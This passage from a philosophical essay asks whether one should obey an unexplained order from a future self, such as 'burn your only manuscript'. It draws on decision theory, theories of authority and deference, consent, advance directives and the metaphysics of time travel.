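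She could also copy the manuscript and then burn the original. If the sender is unsound, she then loses perhaps 10, for the trouble of copying, instead of 500. If the sender is sound, the result depends on why it wanted the manuscript burned. If, for example, a toxic mould is growing on the paper, burning the original would achieve everything the sender wanted, as long as she could copy it safely. But if the danger is in the names in the memoir, the copy is as dangerous as the original.

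Let c be the share of the gain she would still get after making a copy. Copying and then burning is worth about 496 × c − 8, which is better than burning everything if c is above about 0.18. If she thinks the danger is about equally likely to lie in the paper or in the words, c is about 0.5 and she should make the copy. If the memoir's names are the only danger she can think of, c is close to 0 and she shouldn't make a copy, since it would contain the same names.

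Sometimes partial obedience is worse than either obeying or refusing. If the police arrive and find a grate full of burnt paper, they may search for a copy they would not otherwise have suspected. The writer could reduce this risk by leaving the sealed copy with someone who doesn't know what it is, then deciding in a year whether to destroy it.

### When somebody else would pay

So far the writer has been risking her own work. Suppose instead the message is "Burn your sister's only manuscript tonight." She should be much more suspicious, because a sound later self shares her concern for her sister and would hardly ever give that order. If it would do so once in a million messages, and the other figures stay the same, the chance that the sender is sound falls to 0.2%. To justify obeying, the gain would have to be about 500 times the loss.

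Even a favourable calculation wouldn't be enough to justify obeying, because the loss would fall on her sister. Being free to gamble with your own book doesn't entitle you to gamble with someone else's. Unlike Kierkegaard's Abraham, the writer can explain herself, so she can show her sister the letter and ask. If she is unwilling to do that, she should wonder whether she really believes the order.

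In *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, Kant discusses an inquisitor who is about to condemn a heretic, otherwise a good citizen, because he believes God has revealed that unbelievers may be killed. Kant replies that this revelation reached the inquisitor through other men, who also interpreted it, and any of them could have made a mistake. Killing a man for his faith is certainly wrong unless God has ordered it, and the inquisitor can't be certain that God has, so he risks doing something terrible if he condemns the heretic.

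Kant derives this from a general principle: "One oughtn't to venture anything that risks being wrong." He requires you to be certain that an act isn't wrong, not just to think that it may well be right. If you applied this to everything, you could hardly act at all, and in some cases you couldn't safely refuse to act either. But the demand is reasonable for the inquisitor, who does nothing wrong if he lets the heretic live.

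### Acts to rule out in advance

You could follow Kant and decide now never to do certain things, such as killing, on an unexplained order. This would keep you from reasoning that the worse the order is, the more must be at stake for a sound sender to have given it. If you let the imagined stakes grow without limit, that reasoning could justify anything. You also lack the experience to judge whether a sound sender would order a killing once in a million messages or once in a billion.

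The best objection is that such a rule fails in a real emergency. Suppose you are on a railway platform and receive the message "Push the man beside you onto the track." He is carrying a bomb that will kill two hundred people, and your later self, whose judgment is sound, had time to send only those words. If you follow the rule, those people die. You would have wanted to push him if you had known about the bomb, so the rule has made you act against your own values. A missile crew that refused every order it couldn't check would likewise be useless in a real attack.

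But you can't adopt a policy of obeying only in real emergencies, because an unsound sender could send you the same words. Suppose that 99% of 100 million messages come from sound senders, as before, and that a sound sender would order a killing once in ten million messages and an unsound one once in a thousand. There would be about ten justified orders and 1,000 unjustified ones. If you obeyed them all, you would kill about 1,000 people unjustifiably. For the policy to save as many lives as it took, each justified killing would have to save about 100 people on average.

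A policy must also deal with forged messages, unless your test of identity is perfect. If one message in 10,000 that passed the test were forged, and one forgery in ten ordered a killing, there would be about 1,000 more unjustified orders. Knowing that you would obey would also give forgers more reason to send such orders, and they would have none if they knew you would refuse. Even a genuine message may be changed on the way, as when "Don't burn your only manuscript" loses its first word.

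This reply doesn't make the two hundred deaths any less terrible, but fewer people would die under a narrower rule. You could refuse to kill on an unexplained order alone and still act on what you can find out. If you look at the man beside you and see the bomb, you have a reason of your own. If you see nothing, you can still raise the alarm or get people off the platform, which would do little harm if the message was wrong. The rule then leads to deaths only when you can't see the danger and nothing less drastic would prevent it.

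With those limits, it seems right to rule out killing or seriously injuring other people on an unexplained order. This argument is much weaker for burning the writer's own manuscript. A mistake would be a disaster for her, but nobody else would lose the book, unless her later self counts as somebody else. She can accept that risk for herself, so she has less reason to refuse regardless of the figures.

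## Does a later self have the right to give orders?

If the writer burns the book, her later self will have to live without it, and so may seem entitled to a say. The later self's order can serve as evidence of what would be best. If her later self also had a right to give orders, she would have a reason to burn the book just because her later self told her to, even if she had learned everything that self knew and still disagreed.

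The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A doctor making a diagnosis is a theoretical authority, and a legislature setting a speed limit is a practical one. A well-informed later self could easily be a theoretical authority for you, but it is harder to see how it could be a practical one.

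### Orders that replace your reasons

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that an authoritative order gives you a reason to obey that doesn't depend on what it tells you to do. You should keep to 55 mph if the legislature sets that as the speed limit, and to 50 if it chooses 50 instead. Hart also took from Hobbes the idea that someone who gives a command means to cut short the hearer's deliberation.

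Joseph Raz developed that idea. In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs the arguments and decides. They should then act on her decision rather than on the arguments, since they went to her to find out which arguments should win. Raz calls her decision a pre-emptive reason because it gives them a reason to do as she says and a reason not to act on the arguments she has weighed. They may still reject the decision if she was drunk or had taken a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up.

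Suppose your later self is the arbitrator and orders you to resign from your job. You like your colleagues, which is a reason to stay, but your later self remembers liking them and gave the order anyway. If you weigh your fondness for them against the order, you may be counting it twice. Information your later self never had doesn't raise this problem, because your later self can't have weighed it.

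Double counting is a mistake, but you can avoid it without pre-emption. If your estimate of the sender's error rate reflects what you both know, you count your fondness only once.

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting your will to someone else's. Robert Paul Wolff thought that nothing could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that you have a duty always to act on your own moral assessment, and that you violate this duty if you obey an order regardless of the act's merits. Raz answers with the normal justification thesis. Normally, someone has authority over you if you would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by accepting their directives as binding than by deciding for yourself. The directives should also be based on those same reasons.

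A sound sender who has read the firm's accounts might pass this test. A later self that has turned against paid work probably wouldn't, because its order rests on values you don't share. Authority can also be limited in scope. A manager can tell you which tasks to do but can't order you to do something dangerous. Similarly, your later self might pass the test for orders about your career but not about your health.

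Raz adds that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for yourself. Your mother might choose a better husband for you than you would, but most people think the choice is yours. Leaving a job that means little to you is probably not that kind of choice, but burning a book you have spent years writing may well be.

### Does better judgement give anyone a right?

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Suppose you would have a larger pension if you did whatever a certain investor told you. You would have a good reason to follow her tips, but she couldn't demand that you follow them. Ignoring her would be foolish, but it wouldn't wrong her.

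The same seems true of your later self. If it passes Raz's test, it is an excellent adviser and you should usually do as it says. But you already had a reason to do so, because its advice is good evidence. We would need another argument to show that you also owe it obedience.

You might owe your later self obedience if you had agreed to obey, much as you would if you had made a promise. Even consent has limits, and Locke denied that it could empower a ruler "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" his subjects. But hardly anyone has promised to obey their later self. Staying alive isn't a sign of tacit consent either, because you can't avoid having a later self except by dying. David Hume made a similar point against the argument that people who stay in a country tacitly accept its laws. He imagined a man carried onto a ship against his will, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority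 merely by not jumping into a stormy sea.

A duty to look after your own future wouldn't give a later self the right to give you orders either. The philosopher A. John Simmons points out that Amnesty International may do excellent work, but it can't require you to pay dues unless you join. Similarly, you could look after your future in many ways without obeying this letter. You will also have many later selves, and the one who sent the letter has no obvious right to speak for the others.

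People often need a common rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, and may have a duty to follow the one the state picks. This argument for obedience seldom applies to a later self, which can usually remember what you did and so can coordinate with you without giving an order.

### Should you set your own judgement aside?

Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's account to belief. She thinks that if someone is an authority for you on a question, their opinion should replace your other reasons for belief about it. McMyler quotes her as saying that believing someone pre-emptively is parallel to doing what they tell you pre-emptively. Jennifer Lackey and others defend the main rival, the "total evidence" view, on which you should weigh an authority's word along with everything else you know.

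The best argument for pre-emption appeals to track records. Suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no decisions, your later self would get 90 right and you would get 70 right, and that your mistakes are unrelated to its own. You would disagree about 34 decisions, and it would be right about 27 of them. If you always followed it, you would get 90 right. If you followed your own opinion in a random half of the disagreements, you would get only about 80 right.

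But you might not have to pick at random. Suppose you can see that your later self has overlooked something in five of the disagreements. It is wrong in four of them. If you overrule it only in those five, you will get 93 right. Someone who favours pre-emption can reply that your later self was never an authority on those five questions. The two views recommend the same choices, and on both you still have to work out which five questions they are.

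In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip thinks pre-emption is most plausible for people who aren't competent to assess the evidence at all, such as someone without training who tries to interpret climate data. The writer knows less than her later self about what happens to the book, but she is competent to judge what the book means to her. Worsnip also finds strong deference more plausible when nearly all the experts agree than when only one has given an opinion. A letter comes from only one later self. Even if all her later selves wrote to her and agreed, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent experts, because the selves share so many memories.

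Critics of pre-emption say it amounts to blind trust. In a standard example, a doctor who has always given you good advice tells you to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's word replaces your own reasons, you seem to have no grounds left to object. Zagzebski replies that you can be more confident that nobody should take so many pills than that your doctor is a reliable guide to your health. You might be 99% sure of the doctor and 99.9999% sure about the pills. You should therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority on this question.

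The critics may say that this comes too late, because you had already set aside the evidence that the advice was absurd. But you haven't forgotten that evidence. The rule may require only that you don't accept someone as an authority on a question and then ignore what they say about it. You can comply by doing as they say or by no longer accepting them as an authority, and your own evidence can help you decide which.

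This reply spares pre-emption its absurd results, but it gives up much of what made the view distinctive, because your opinion of the order now affects whether you follow it, by changing your opinion of the sender. The writer reasoned the same way when her confidence in her later self fell from 99% to 17%.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) defends a total evidence view of when people should rely on AI systems, and its conditions apply well to letters from a future self. A user should hold back if the question lies outside the system's tested domain, if the system makes systematic errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. Lange also worries about systems that give a verdict without reasons, because a user who sets their own reasons aside for such a verdict has none to replace them. The recipient of "Resign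 today" would have the same problem if they obeyed.

### Whose consent counts?

It can be wrong for an adviser to force advice on you even when the advice is good, so Bernstein's traveller with the tattoo needle also raises the question of whose consent should prevail. Bernstein considers three ways to settle it.

The first gives priority to the future self, since it may know things that the present self doesn't. Bernstein tests this with Joe, who is fully rational and not depressed. Suppose, as some philosophers argue, that such a person is entitled to end his own life. Joe's future self knows that an apocalypse is coming and that his past self's life will be full of suffering, so he travels back to remove his past self from existence. Bernstein thinks it would still be wrong for him to do this by force. She says the same about the tattoo, since hindsight doesn't necessarily override the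 wishes of the person being forced.

On the second approach, neither self has priority. Once the traveller arrives, this moment is the present for both selves, so each can claim the privileges of being present. Bernstein compares them to "epistemic peers", who are equally competent and have the same evidence but still disagree. She leaves it to experts on disagreement to decide whether you should give a peer's view the same weight as your own, more weight, or no independent weight.

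The comparison is loose, because the traveller usually has more evidence than you. Two people can also split the difference between credences of 0.2 and 0.6, but not between having a tattoo and not having one. If we treat the two selves as equals, they are more like joint owners of a house who disagree about knocking down a wall. Neither may do it without the other's consent, so the wall stays up. Equal standing would therefore also allow you to refuse the tattoo.

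The third approach gives priority to the present self. Bernstein supports it with Tom Dougherty's work on "fickle consent". Suppose you want a tattoo but always lose your nerve. On Tuesday you tell a friend to tattoo you on Thursday no matter what, and on Thursday you beg her not to. She should stop, because what you say on Thursday counts for more than what you said on Tuesday. Bernstein suggests that present consent likewise counts for more than consent a traveller brings from the future.

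But Thursday's refusal might count in the friend's case either because Thursday's self is the one about to be tattooed or because it spoke last. If the last word is what matters, the traveller should win, because its demand comes after your refusal in the order of your own life. But suppose your friend stops on Thursday, and on Friday you wish she had gone ahead. Your regret doesn't mean that she should have held you down. So what matters seems to be whether the person being tattooed consents at the time.

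This rule assumes that the present self is competent. Without that assumption, it would imply that Ulysses's crew should have untied him when he begged. But the rule casts doubt on Parfit's verdict about the Russian's wife, since her husband was competent when he asked her to revoke the gift of land. If she owed the promise only to him, he could release her from it in middle age, though the peasants might have a claim of their own if they had been counting on the gift.

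A letter from her future self can't physically force the writer to burn her book, so she still consents or refuses for herself. The priority of present consent only confirms that the decision is hers, and she can still make it badly.

### One agent or many?

Owens's denial that anyone can command themselves leaves room for a later self to command you if it is enough like another person.

Hedden's time-slice view suggests that a later self can be a separate party, but has no more right to command you than a stranger with the same information. Sarah Moss defends a similar position in "Updating as Communication" (2012), which treats changing your mind as one time slice passing information to another, much as one speaker informs another.

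A later self could still have a stranger's ordinary moral claims. Parfit suggested that we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. This is a good reason not to ruin your health, but a duty not to harm your later self falls well short of a duty to obey it.

Michael Bratman thinks agency depends much more on connections over time. People make plans and don't reopen them whenever their preferences shift. In one of his examples, a pianist plays in a club every night after dinner with a friend who loves good wine. In the morning the pianist decides not to drink before playing. When the bottle arrives he wants a glass, but he knows he will be glad afterwards if he refuses. Bratman thinks he can rationally keep to his plan, partly because of how he will look back on it.

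Here a later self's view matters as a judgement on a plan the pianist made himself. "Resign today" doesn't belong to any plan of yours. If anything, Bratman's view favours the writer's plan to finish her book until she has good reason to reconsider it, though she may decide that the letter is such a reason.

Christine Korsgaard argued against Parfit in 1989 that you have to think of yourself as one agent in order to act at all. You have only one body, so when your wishes conflict you must still settle on something to do, and most of what you do, such as writing a book, takes time. For Korsgaard, then, you and your later self are one agent. But it is hard to see how this would entitle your later self to give you orders. As one agent, you govern yourself by deliberating about what to do, and an order that you follow without seeing its point bypasses your deliberation.

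Neither view gives the later self a right to command. If it is a separate person, it needs some basis for authority over you, and we haven't found one. If it is the same person as you, it can share your plans and give you excellent advice, but Owens's objection applies.

### When the earlier self gives the orders

In medicine, an earlier self can give binding instructions to a later one. An advance directive states which treatments a person would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy with her mystery novels, painting and peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin asks us to imagine that, while still competent, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Should doctors now treat her for a dangerous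 illness?

Dworkin thought they should respect the directive. He distinguished interests in having pleasant experiences from "critical" interests, which come from a person's convictions about what makes their whole life good. Margo can no longer form such convictions, so in his view the earlier Margo still has the authority to decide. Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued that people who sign directives often know too little about what living with dementia will be like, and that doctors should protect the patient in front of them.

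In 1999 Agnieszka Jaworska proposed a different test: whether the patient can still value things, in the sense of thinking them worth caring about. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can, even when they can no longer plan how to pursue what they value. One man she describes took great pride in helping with a research project and dismissed the other activities at his day centre as "filler". Jaworska thinks others should take such patients' values seriously and help the patients act on them.

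None of these positions supports a later self's right to give orders to a healthy earlier one. Dworkin gives one self authority over another only when the other has lost the capacity to decide, and the writer receiving the order hasn't lost it. By Jaworska's test her present values count, and Dresser would protect her because she is the one now living with the decision. Dresser's complaint about ignorance applies less to a message from the future, because its sender has lived through the recipient's situation, though the sender may remember it badly.

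Self-binding contracts come closer to ordinary commands. Someone with bipolar disorder may agree while well that doctors should treat them during a manic episode, even if they object at the time. You could make a similar arrangement with your later self by deciding now to obey any verified message about money that gives a date and involves no more than £1,000. You would then have consented to your later self's authority within those limits. But the psychiatric contract overrides the patient's later objections because the illness affects their judgement. Dougherty's reasoning suggests that you can withdraw from your arrangement if you are well when the message comes and have changed your mind.

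### What does obeying cost?

It can be right to obey an order that nobody had a right to give you, but you may still lose something by obeying. In 1973 Bernard Williams described Jim, a traveller who meets a captain about to have twenty villagers shot. If Jim shoots one of them himself, the captain will free the rest. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he objected to treating the answer as obvious. People build their lives around certain projects and convictions. Williams argued that if they must drop these whenever another action would produce better overall results, they lose their integrity, because their actions no longer come from what they care about.

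The book is that kind of project for the writer. Jim knows what he would achieve by firing, while she would be destroying years of work without knowing why. If her later self still cares about what she cares about, the order may serve her deepest commitments. But she can't experience the act that way tonight, and she may never learn that it was true. This harm counts toward the value of keeping the book, though a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

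Obeying has a different drawback when the order concerns what is morally right. Alison Hills (2009) imagines Eleanor, who realizes that eating meat raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Her belief may be true, but she doesn't understand why, so she couldn't explain it or apply the same reasons to a new case. Hills thinks we should aim for moral understanding, partly because without it we can't do the right thing for the right reasons.

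How far this applies to a letter depends on what the letter leaves out. Worsnip notes that the debate about moral deference concerns only the moral questions that remain once you know all the nonmoral facts. If "Give your savings away tonight" comes from a later self who has learned of a famine, the missing reason is a nonmoral fact, and you can accept such facts from others without any moral failing. If your later self has learned no new facts but has changed its mind about what the rich owe to the poor, you are in Eleanor's position. David Enoch defends deferring even then, because the people you might wrong have more at stake than you have in working out the answer for yourself. His argument is persuasive when your later self is clearly the better judge, but you can't tell from the letter alone whether it is.

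If a soldier obeys a mistaken order, his officer takes some or all of the blame. If the writer obeys a mistaken order from her later self, she has no one else to blame. Suppose she burns her book, then ten years later gets drunk and sends the order to burn it. On the night of the fire she wasn't at fault for drinking ten years later, but she was at fault if she could have made a safe copy and didn't bother. If the book was her sister's, her sister can reasonably expect an apology and compensation from her, and the order doesn't excuse her.

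She can also be wrong to refuse. If she keeps the memoir and the police find the names in it, people may die because she didn't obey. Whether she is to blame depends on what she had reason to believe that night, including how likely it was that the sender was sound. Her later self may be angry with her, but if it had room to explain the danger and sent only an order, it shares the blame for her refusal.

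## What does the arrival of the message itself tell you?

How much a later self could have explained depends on what it knows, and that depends on the kind of timeline it writes from.

### What the sender remembers

Suppose the timeline can be changed, and the writer kept her manuscript but ten years later sends back the order to burn it. She knows what keeping it led to, but she can only predict what burning it would do.

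On a fixed timeline, a sender who burned the book can only guess what would have happened if she had kept it, while a sender who kept it already knows that her order to burn it won't work.

| Timeline | That night, the sender | Knows the results of | Has to guess the results of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable | got no letter and kept the book | keeping it | burning it |
| Fixed | got the letter and burned the book | burning it | keeping it |
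| Fixed | got the letter and kept the book | keeping it | burning it |

A sender who has never tried what it recommends can still be a good guide if it writes only when things have gone badly. Suppose that staying in your job and resigning look equally promising tonight, and that their outcomes are independent. Your later self stayed, and it would order you to resign only if its life turned out to be among the worst sixth of those you might have expected. Resigning would then be a mistake only if it led to an even worse life. There is a one in six chance that resigning also leads to a life in the worst sixth, and an even chance that such a life is worse than the one you got by staying, so only one order in twelve would be wrong. The manuscript is different because burning it looks much worse from the start than keeping it.

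The kind of timeline also affects why a sender would write. If the letter rewinds history, as in the story of Meena, it erases the ten years the sender has lived, and a sound sender wouldn't give those up lightly. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis 1976) describes another possibility, in which time branches and both branches are real. The traveller, Tim, kills his grandfather in one branch, but the grandfather lives on in the other. A sender in Tim's position can't rescue herself or her own friends by writing, only you and your friends. She has nothing to gain by lying to you, but she may take less care over a life she won't have to live.

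On a fixed timeline, nobody can change the past, but Lewis thinks a time traveller can still affect it, in the sense that it would have been different without him. If the writer would have kept her book without the letter, then the letter is why she burned it.

But a fixed timeline limits what a letter can contain. The most persuasive thing a sender could write is "I kept it, and the police found the names." This can't be both true and effective, because if it is true, you will keep the book. A sender who obeyed has no disaster of their own to report, so the lack of one is no reason to distrust the letter. A clear-headed sender who remembered refusing would see little point in giving the order, so an order from a clear-headed sender probably comes from one who obeyed and doesn't much regret it.

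The message shows that the sender lived long enough to write it, whether the timeline is changeable or fixed. If the timeline is changeable, the sender kept the book and was still alive ten years later, which is some evidence that refusing to burn it is safe. If the timeline is fixed, the sender did whatever you are about to do. So if you burn the book, the sender burned it too, and their survival doesn't show that keeping it would have been safe.

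You also never hear from the selves who died. Suppose a boat trip has an even chance of killing you, and you would send back a letter saying "Take the boat" if you took it and survived. On a changeable timeline, if the danger is that the hull may be rotten, the letter shows that the hull is sound. But if the danger is a squall that strikes at random each time history runs, your chance of drowning is still one half.

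### Orders that come from nowhere

In one of Lewis's examples, a time traveller tells his younger self how to build a time machine. He knows how because, when he was younger, his older self told him. Nobody ever worked out the design. Ordinary speech or memory explains each step, but nothing explains the loop as a whole. Lewis finds this strange but not impossible. He points out that almost everyone already accepts that God, the Big Bang or the decay of a tritium atom has no cause.

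"Burn your only manuscript tonight" could have the same kind of history. You burn the book because of the letter, and ten years later you rewrite the letter from memory because you feel you ought to. No one ever had a reason to burn the book, so the order carries no information about it.

A paper by Stephanie Rennick in the collection *Time Travel* compares loops like this with ones that arise from foreknowledge alone. Even an ordinary forecast can bring about what it predicts. If a forecast convinces you that you will hate your job in ten years, you may stop making an effort and come to hate it for that reason. The forecast would be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence that anything was wrong with the job.

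In Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry tries to use such a loop as a calculator. He has a device that takes him back in time on a fixed timeline. A friend multiplies two three-digit primes and gives him the product. Harry plans to find the primes by reading a sheet of paper from his later self. If the sheet is blank, he will send back a first guess. If it contains a wrong guess, he will send back the next guess on his list, and if it contains the right answer, he will send back the same numbers. What he sends must match what he received, and only the right answer seems to make that possible. He unfolds the paper and reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in slightly shaky handwriting. Then he copies out the words and sends them back.

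Harry forgot that he might abandon his plan. Any message that would lead him to send the same message is consistent, including a warning that frightens him into copying it. Some readers suggested he should have treated anything other than a pair of numbers as a blank sheet. But that would still allow histories in which something prevents him from finishing the experiment, such as his own death.

In an online discussion of the scene, one reader said he would always give reasons for any advice he sent to his former self. This would rule out many loops in which he received an order only because it happened to be consistent. He would make an exception when he had no time to explain, so a bare order from himself would mean that something really bad was happening. Another reader objected that he would be only one of the constraints that a consistent history has to satisfy, not the source of the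 advice, and would reproduce the message rather than choose it. The first reader replied that he was both. Someone else added that you don't have to reproduce a message, and that if you would refuse to, you will never have to.

The objection assumes that someone who already knows what they will write can't be choosing to write it. Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives good reason to doubt this. In one of her examples, you pay some neuroscientists to make sure you decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold day you decide to stay on the couch, though you remain confident the scientists will change your mind. At 7:30 you think you may as well go, and you do. You knew you would decide to walk, but you still had to decide. In the same way, your later self may remember every word of the letter and still have to decide whether to send it.

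How far you can trust the order therefore depends on whether you, as the sender, would have passed it on whatever it was. Suppose that 500 different unexplained orders could each form a consistent loop for someone who copies out any letter she receives, and that only five of them are useful. If all 500 are equally likely, an order that reaches her has a 1% chance of being useful. Now suppose she sends an order only if she has since found a reason for it. She finds one for each of the five useful orders, but also persuades herself that she has found one for five of the useless ones. Her chance of having received a useful order is then 50%. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how to compare the probabilities of consistent histories.

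### If the letter reports what you did

On a fixed timeline, your later self could write "I burned the manuscript." If that is true, do you still have a choice?

Lewis also assumes a fixed timeline when he discusses Tim's attempt to kill his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, a clear view and plenty of practice, so in the ordinary sense he can do it. But the grandfather lived until 1957, and given that fact, Tim can't. Lewis thinks both claims are true, because "can" is relative to a set of facts. Tim will fail for some commonplace reason, such as a distracting noise or a loss of nerve. If the letter is true and you try to keep the manuscript, you will fail for a similar reason.

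Fifty years after Lewis's paper, Garrett and Joaquin (2026) observe in *Introduction to the Special Issue on David Lewis’s “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”* that critics have disagreed with him at every stage of his argument. In his article in the issue, Garrett argues that Lewis concedes too much to fatalism. Suppose a garden gate was open all day on 1 May 1921, and Tim walks past it that day. Garrett thinks Tim can close the gate in every sense of "can", though he won't. By the same reasoning, you can keep your manuscript even if the letter correctly reports that you burned it.

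If many people tried to defy such letters, a long run of accidents would have to stop them. Huw Price once argued that this made time travel about as improbable as science can show anything to be. In the special issue he accepts that the argument begs the question, since the accidents are unlikely only if there are no time travellers. He still thinks the standards we use to choose between scientific theories make it reasonable to find time travel highly implausible. Anyone who agrees should want much better evidence of a letter's origin than matching handwriting.

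Even a letter you have excellent reason to trust shouldn't make you do something foolish. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines that you can take either $1 or $100, and that a reliable oracle tells you that you will take the $1. He thinks you should take the $100. As you lean towards the $100, you get evidence that the oracle was wrong or that you misheard, so your confidence in the prophecy should fall. If you take the $1 after all, the oracle was right and you made a bad choice. Likewise, reading "I burned the manuscript" in a letter from your future self is no reason to burn it.

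Hieronymi explains that giving in to such a prediction is a mistake because you should plan around a future event as though it were fixed only if your choices make no difference to it. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a fatal illness whatever you do, there is no point in trying to change the outcome, even though it is uncertain. But whether you marry your partner depends on your decision, even if you are certain that you will, and so does whether you burn a book tonight.

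Sometimes, though, you have good reason to expect that you will act against your own judgement. Hieronymi compares Oedipus, who learns from an oracle that he will kill his father, with Professor Procrastinate, who knows he will never get round to a review he ought to write. She thinks Oedipus may have no better option than to resist. It would be irresponsible for the professor to rely on willpower, since he could decline the invitation. The writer is more like the professor. If she thinks burning the book is a mistake but fears she will obey the letter anyway, she can give a copy to a friend this afternoon.

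A prediction also doesn't excuse behaviour you would otherwise condemn. Hieronymi borrows Stephen White's example of Pierre, who knows he is bad at keeping secrets. He reveals a friend's secret today to impress people, on the grounds that he would have let it slip eventually. His defence would be much better if he were speaking now to prevent a more damaging disclosure later. Someone who has always wanted to walk out on their colleagues mid-project should be equally suspicious of the comfort they take in a letter that reads "I resigned."

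### Does a letter from next year keep you safe?

A letter can reveal an outcome instead of an act. Suppose a ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, but you learn from a reliable letter that the coin will land tails. You obviously shouldn't buy the ticket, but a causal decision theory that uses only the chances would recommend it. Buying the ticket doesn't affect the coin, and heads has a chance of 50%, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25.

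Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, sees a deeper difficulty for Lewis. Lewis allows evidence of this sort to override the known chances when he discusses chance, but not to override beliefs about causes when he discusses Newcomb's problem. Price thinks these positions are in tension and that causation must be partly subjective. Gallow interprets Price as holding that you have causal control even over past events if they are correlated with your choice.

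Spencer (2018) denies that the case is possible. He uses "crystal ball" for anything in the present that carries news of still-undetermined parts of the future, including states of a time traveller's brain, and he holds that there are no crystal balls. In his view, if a letter reliably reports tails, the chance of tails is already higher than 50%, and causal decision theory gives the right advice.

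Gallow keeps the chance at 50% but argues that you should instead ask what would happen if you bought the ticket. Buying it has no effect on the coin, so the coin would still land tails and you would lose $50. People already reason this way about ordinary bets. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, you think "I would have won." Causal and evidential theory then agree that you shouldn't buy the ticket. This is the simplest of the three answers because it requires neither a new view of causation nor a ban on letters from the future.

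The two theories disagree when your choice does affect the outcome. In a case that Gallow calls the pauper's problem, you are going into battle tomorrow and could spend your life savings on armour. You have a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it. Surviving is worth 100 to you and keeping your savings is worth 10. Then an oracle tells you that you will survive. A letter from yourself, dated next year, would tell you the same thing.

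| | Value of buying armour | Value of not buying |
|---|---|---|
| Without the letter | 90 | 20 |
| Evidential theory, with the letter | 100 | 110 |
| Causal theory, with the letter, if you are sure you will buy | 100 | 20 |
| Causal theory, with the letter, if you are sure you won't buy | 90 | 110 |

Under evidential theory, you should save your money. Given the letter, you are certain to survive with or without armour, so buying it would waste 10.

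Causal theory asks what would have happened if you had chosen differently. If you are going to buy the armour, the letter comes from a self who would probably have died without it. If you aren't going to buy it, the letter comes from a self who was lucky, and buying the armour would have cost you your savings and exposed you to a 10% risk of death. The theory recommends buying if you think the chance that you will buy is above 20%, and not buying if you think it is below 20%.

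It is odd for advice to depend on what you expect to do. Gallow agrees that this is a problem for causal theory, but he points out that it arises even without foreknowledge. Suppose your fairy godmother has left you a cake in whichever of two cities she predicted you would visit. Under causal theory, you should go to whichever city you expect to visit, although nobody in the story has seen the future. Gallow thinks you should buy the armour no matter how likely you think you are to buy it.

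Comparing policies supports him. Suppose that the timeline is fixed, that you would certainly write to yourself if you survived, and that consistent histories are likely in proportion to their ordinary chances. If you always buy armour, you survive 90% of the time. If you buy it unless a letter comes, only two kinds of history are consistent. In one, a letter comes, you go without armour, and you survive to send the letter. In the other, no letter comes, you buy armour, and you die, so you never send one. Surviving without armour and dying in it each have an ordinary chance of 10%, so the two histories are equally likely, and relying on letters cuts your chance of survival from 90% to 50%.

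The probabilities assigned to the histories are a guess, but the calculation shows something that evidential theory misses once the letter has arrived. An updateless agent, which settles its responses in advance, would buy the armour given these figures. Evidential theory's mistake would also be dangerous for the writer. If she has a letter dated ten years ahead and the timeline is fixed, she may be alive in ten years only because she burned a memoir that the police are looking for. The mistake could lead her to think that the letter makes it safe to keep the memoir.

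### Choosing a policy before any letter comes

If you might receive messages from a later self, you could decide now whether to always obey them, never obey them, or obey only those that come with a reason you can check or a code word agreed on beforehand.

Suppose the earlier figures for the job and the manuscript hold, and mistaken orders come in 5% of the cases where resigning isn't better and 1% of the cases where burning isn't better. Suppose also that half of correct orders, but only one in 500 mistaken ones, come with a reason that passes your check. The code word appears in 80% of correct orders and 2% of mistaken ones. The table gives each policy's average value on an occasion when such an order might come.

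| Policy | Job | Manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 8.1 | −4.1 |
| Never obey | 0 | 0 |
| Obey only with a reason that checks out | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Obey only with the code word | 7.2 | 0.6 |

On these figures, you would do best to follow bare orders about the job and insist on the code word for the manuscript. Requiring reasons protects you best against mistakes, but you would also ignore half of the good orders, including those from a sender who had no time to explain.

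Your policy also affects what your later self sends, because it remembers the policy. If you never obey, it has little reason to send orders, but it may instead send news that you can weigh for yourself, such as "The firm goes bankrupt on Thursday". So by refusing all orders, you lose less than the amount in the table if the message has room for a sentence, but the full amount if it has room for only two words. If you always obey, any order that you would both follow and later pass on can form a loop.

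A short code word can show more than who sent the message. You could decide tonight to include one word if you are well, free and still care about the same things, and a different word if someone is forcing you to write. Someone coercing your later self wouldn't know which word was which. The code is little help against value drift, since a later self whose values have changed may not have noticed, or may think the change is an improvement. You also have to choose the words before any letter arrives, because the absence of a code you never agreed on means nothing.

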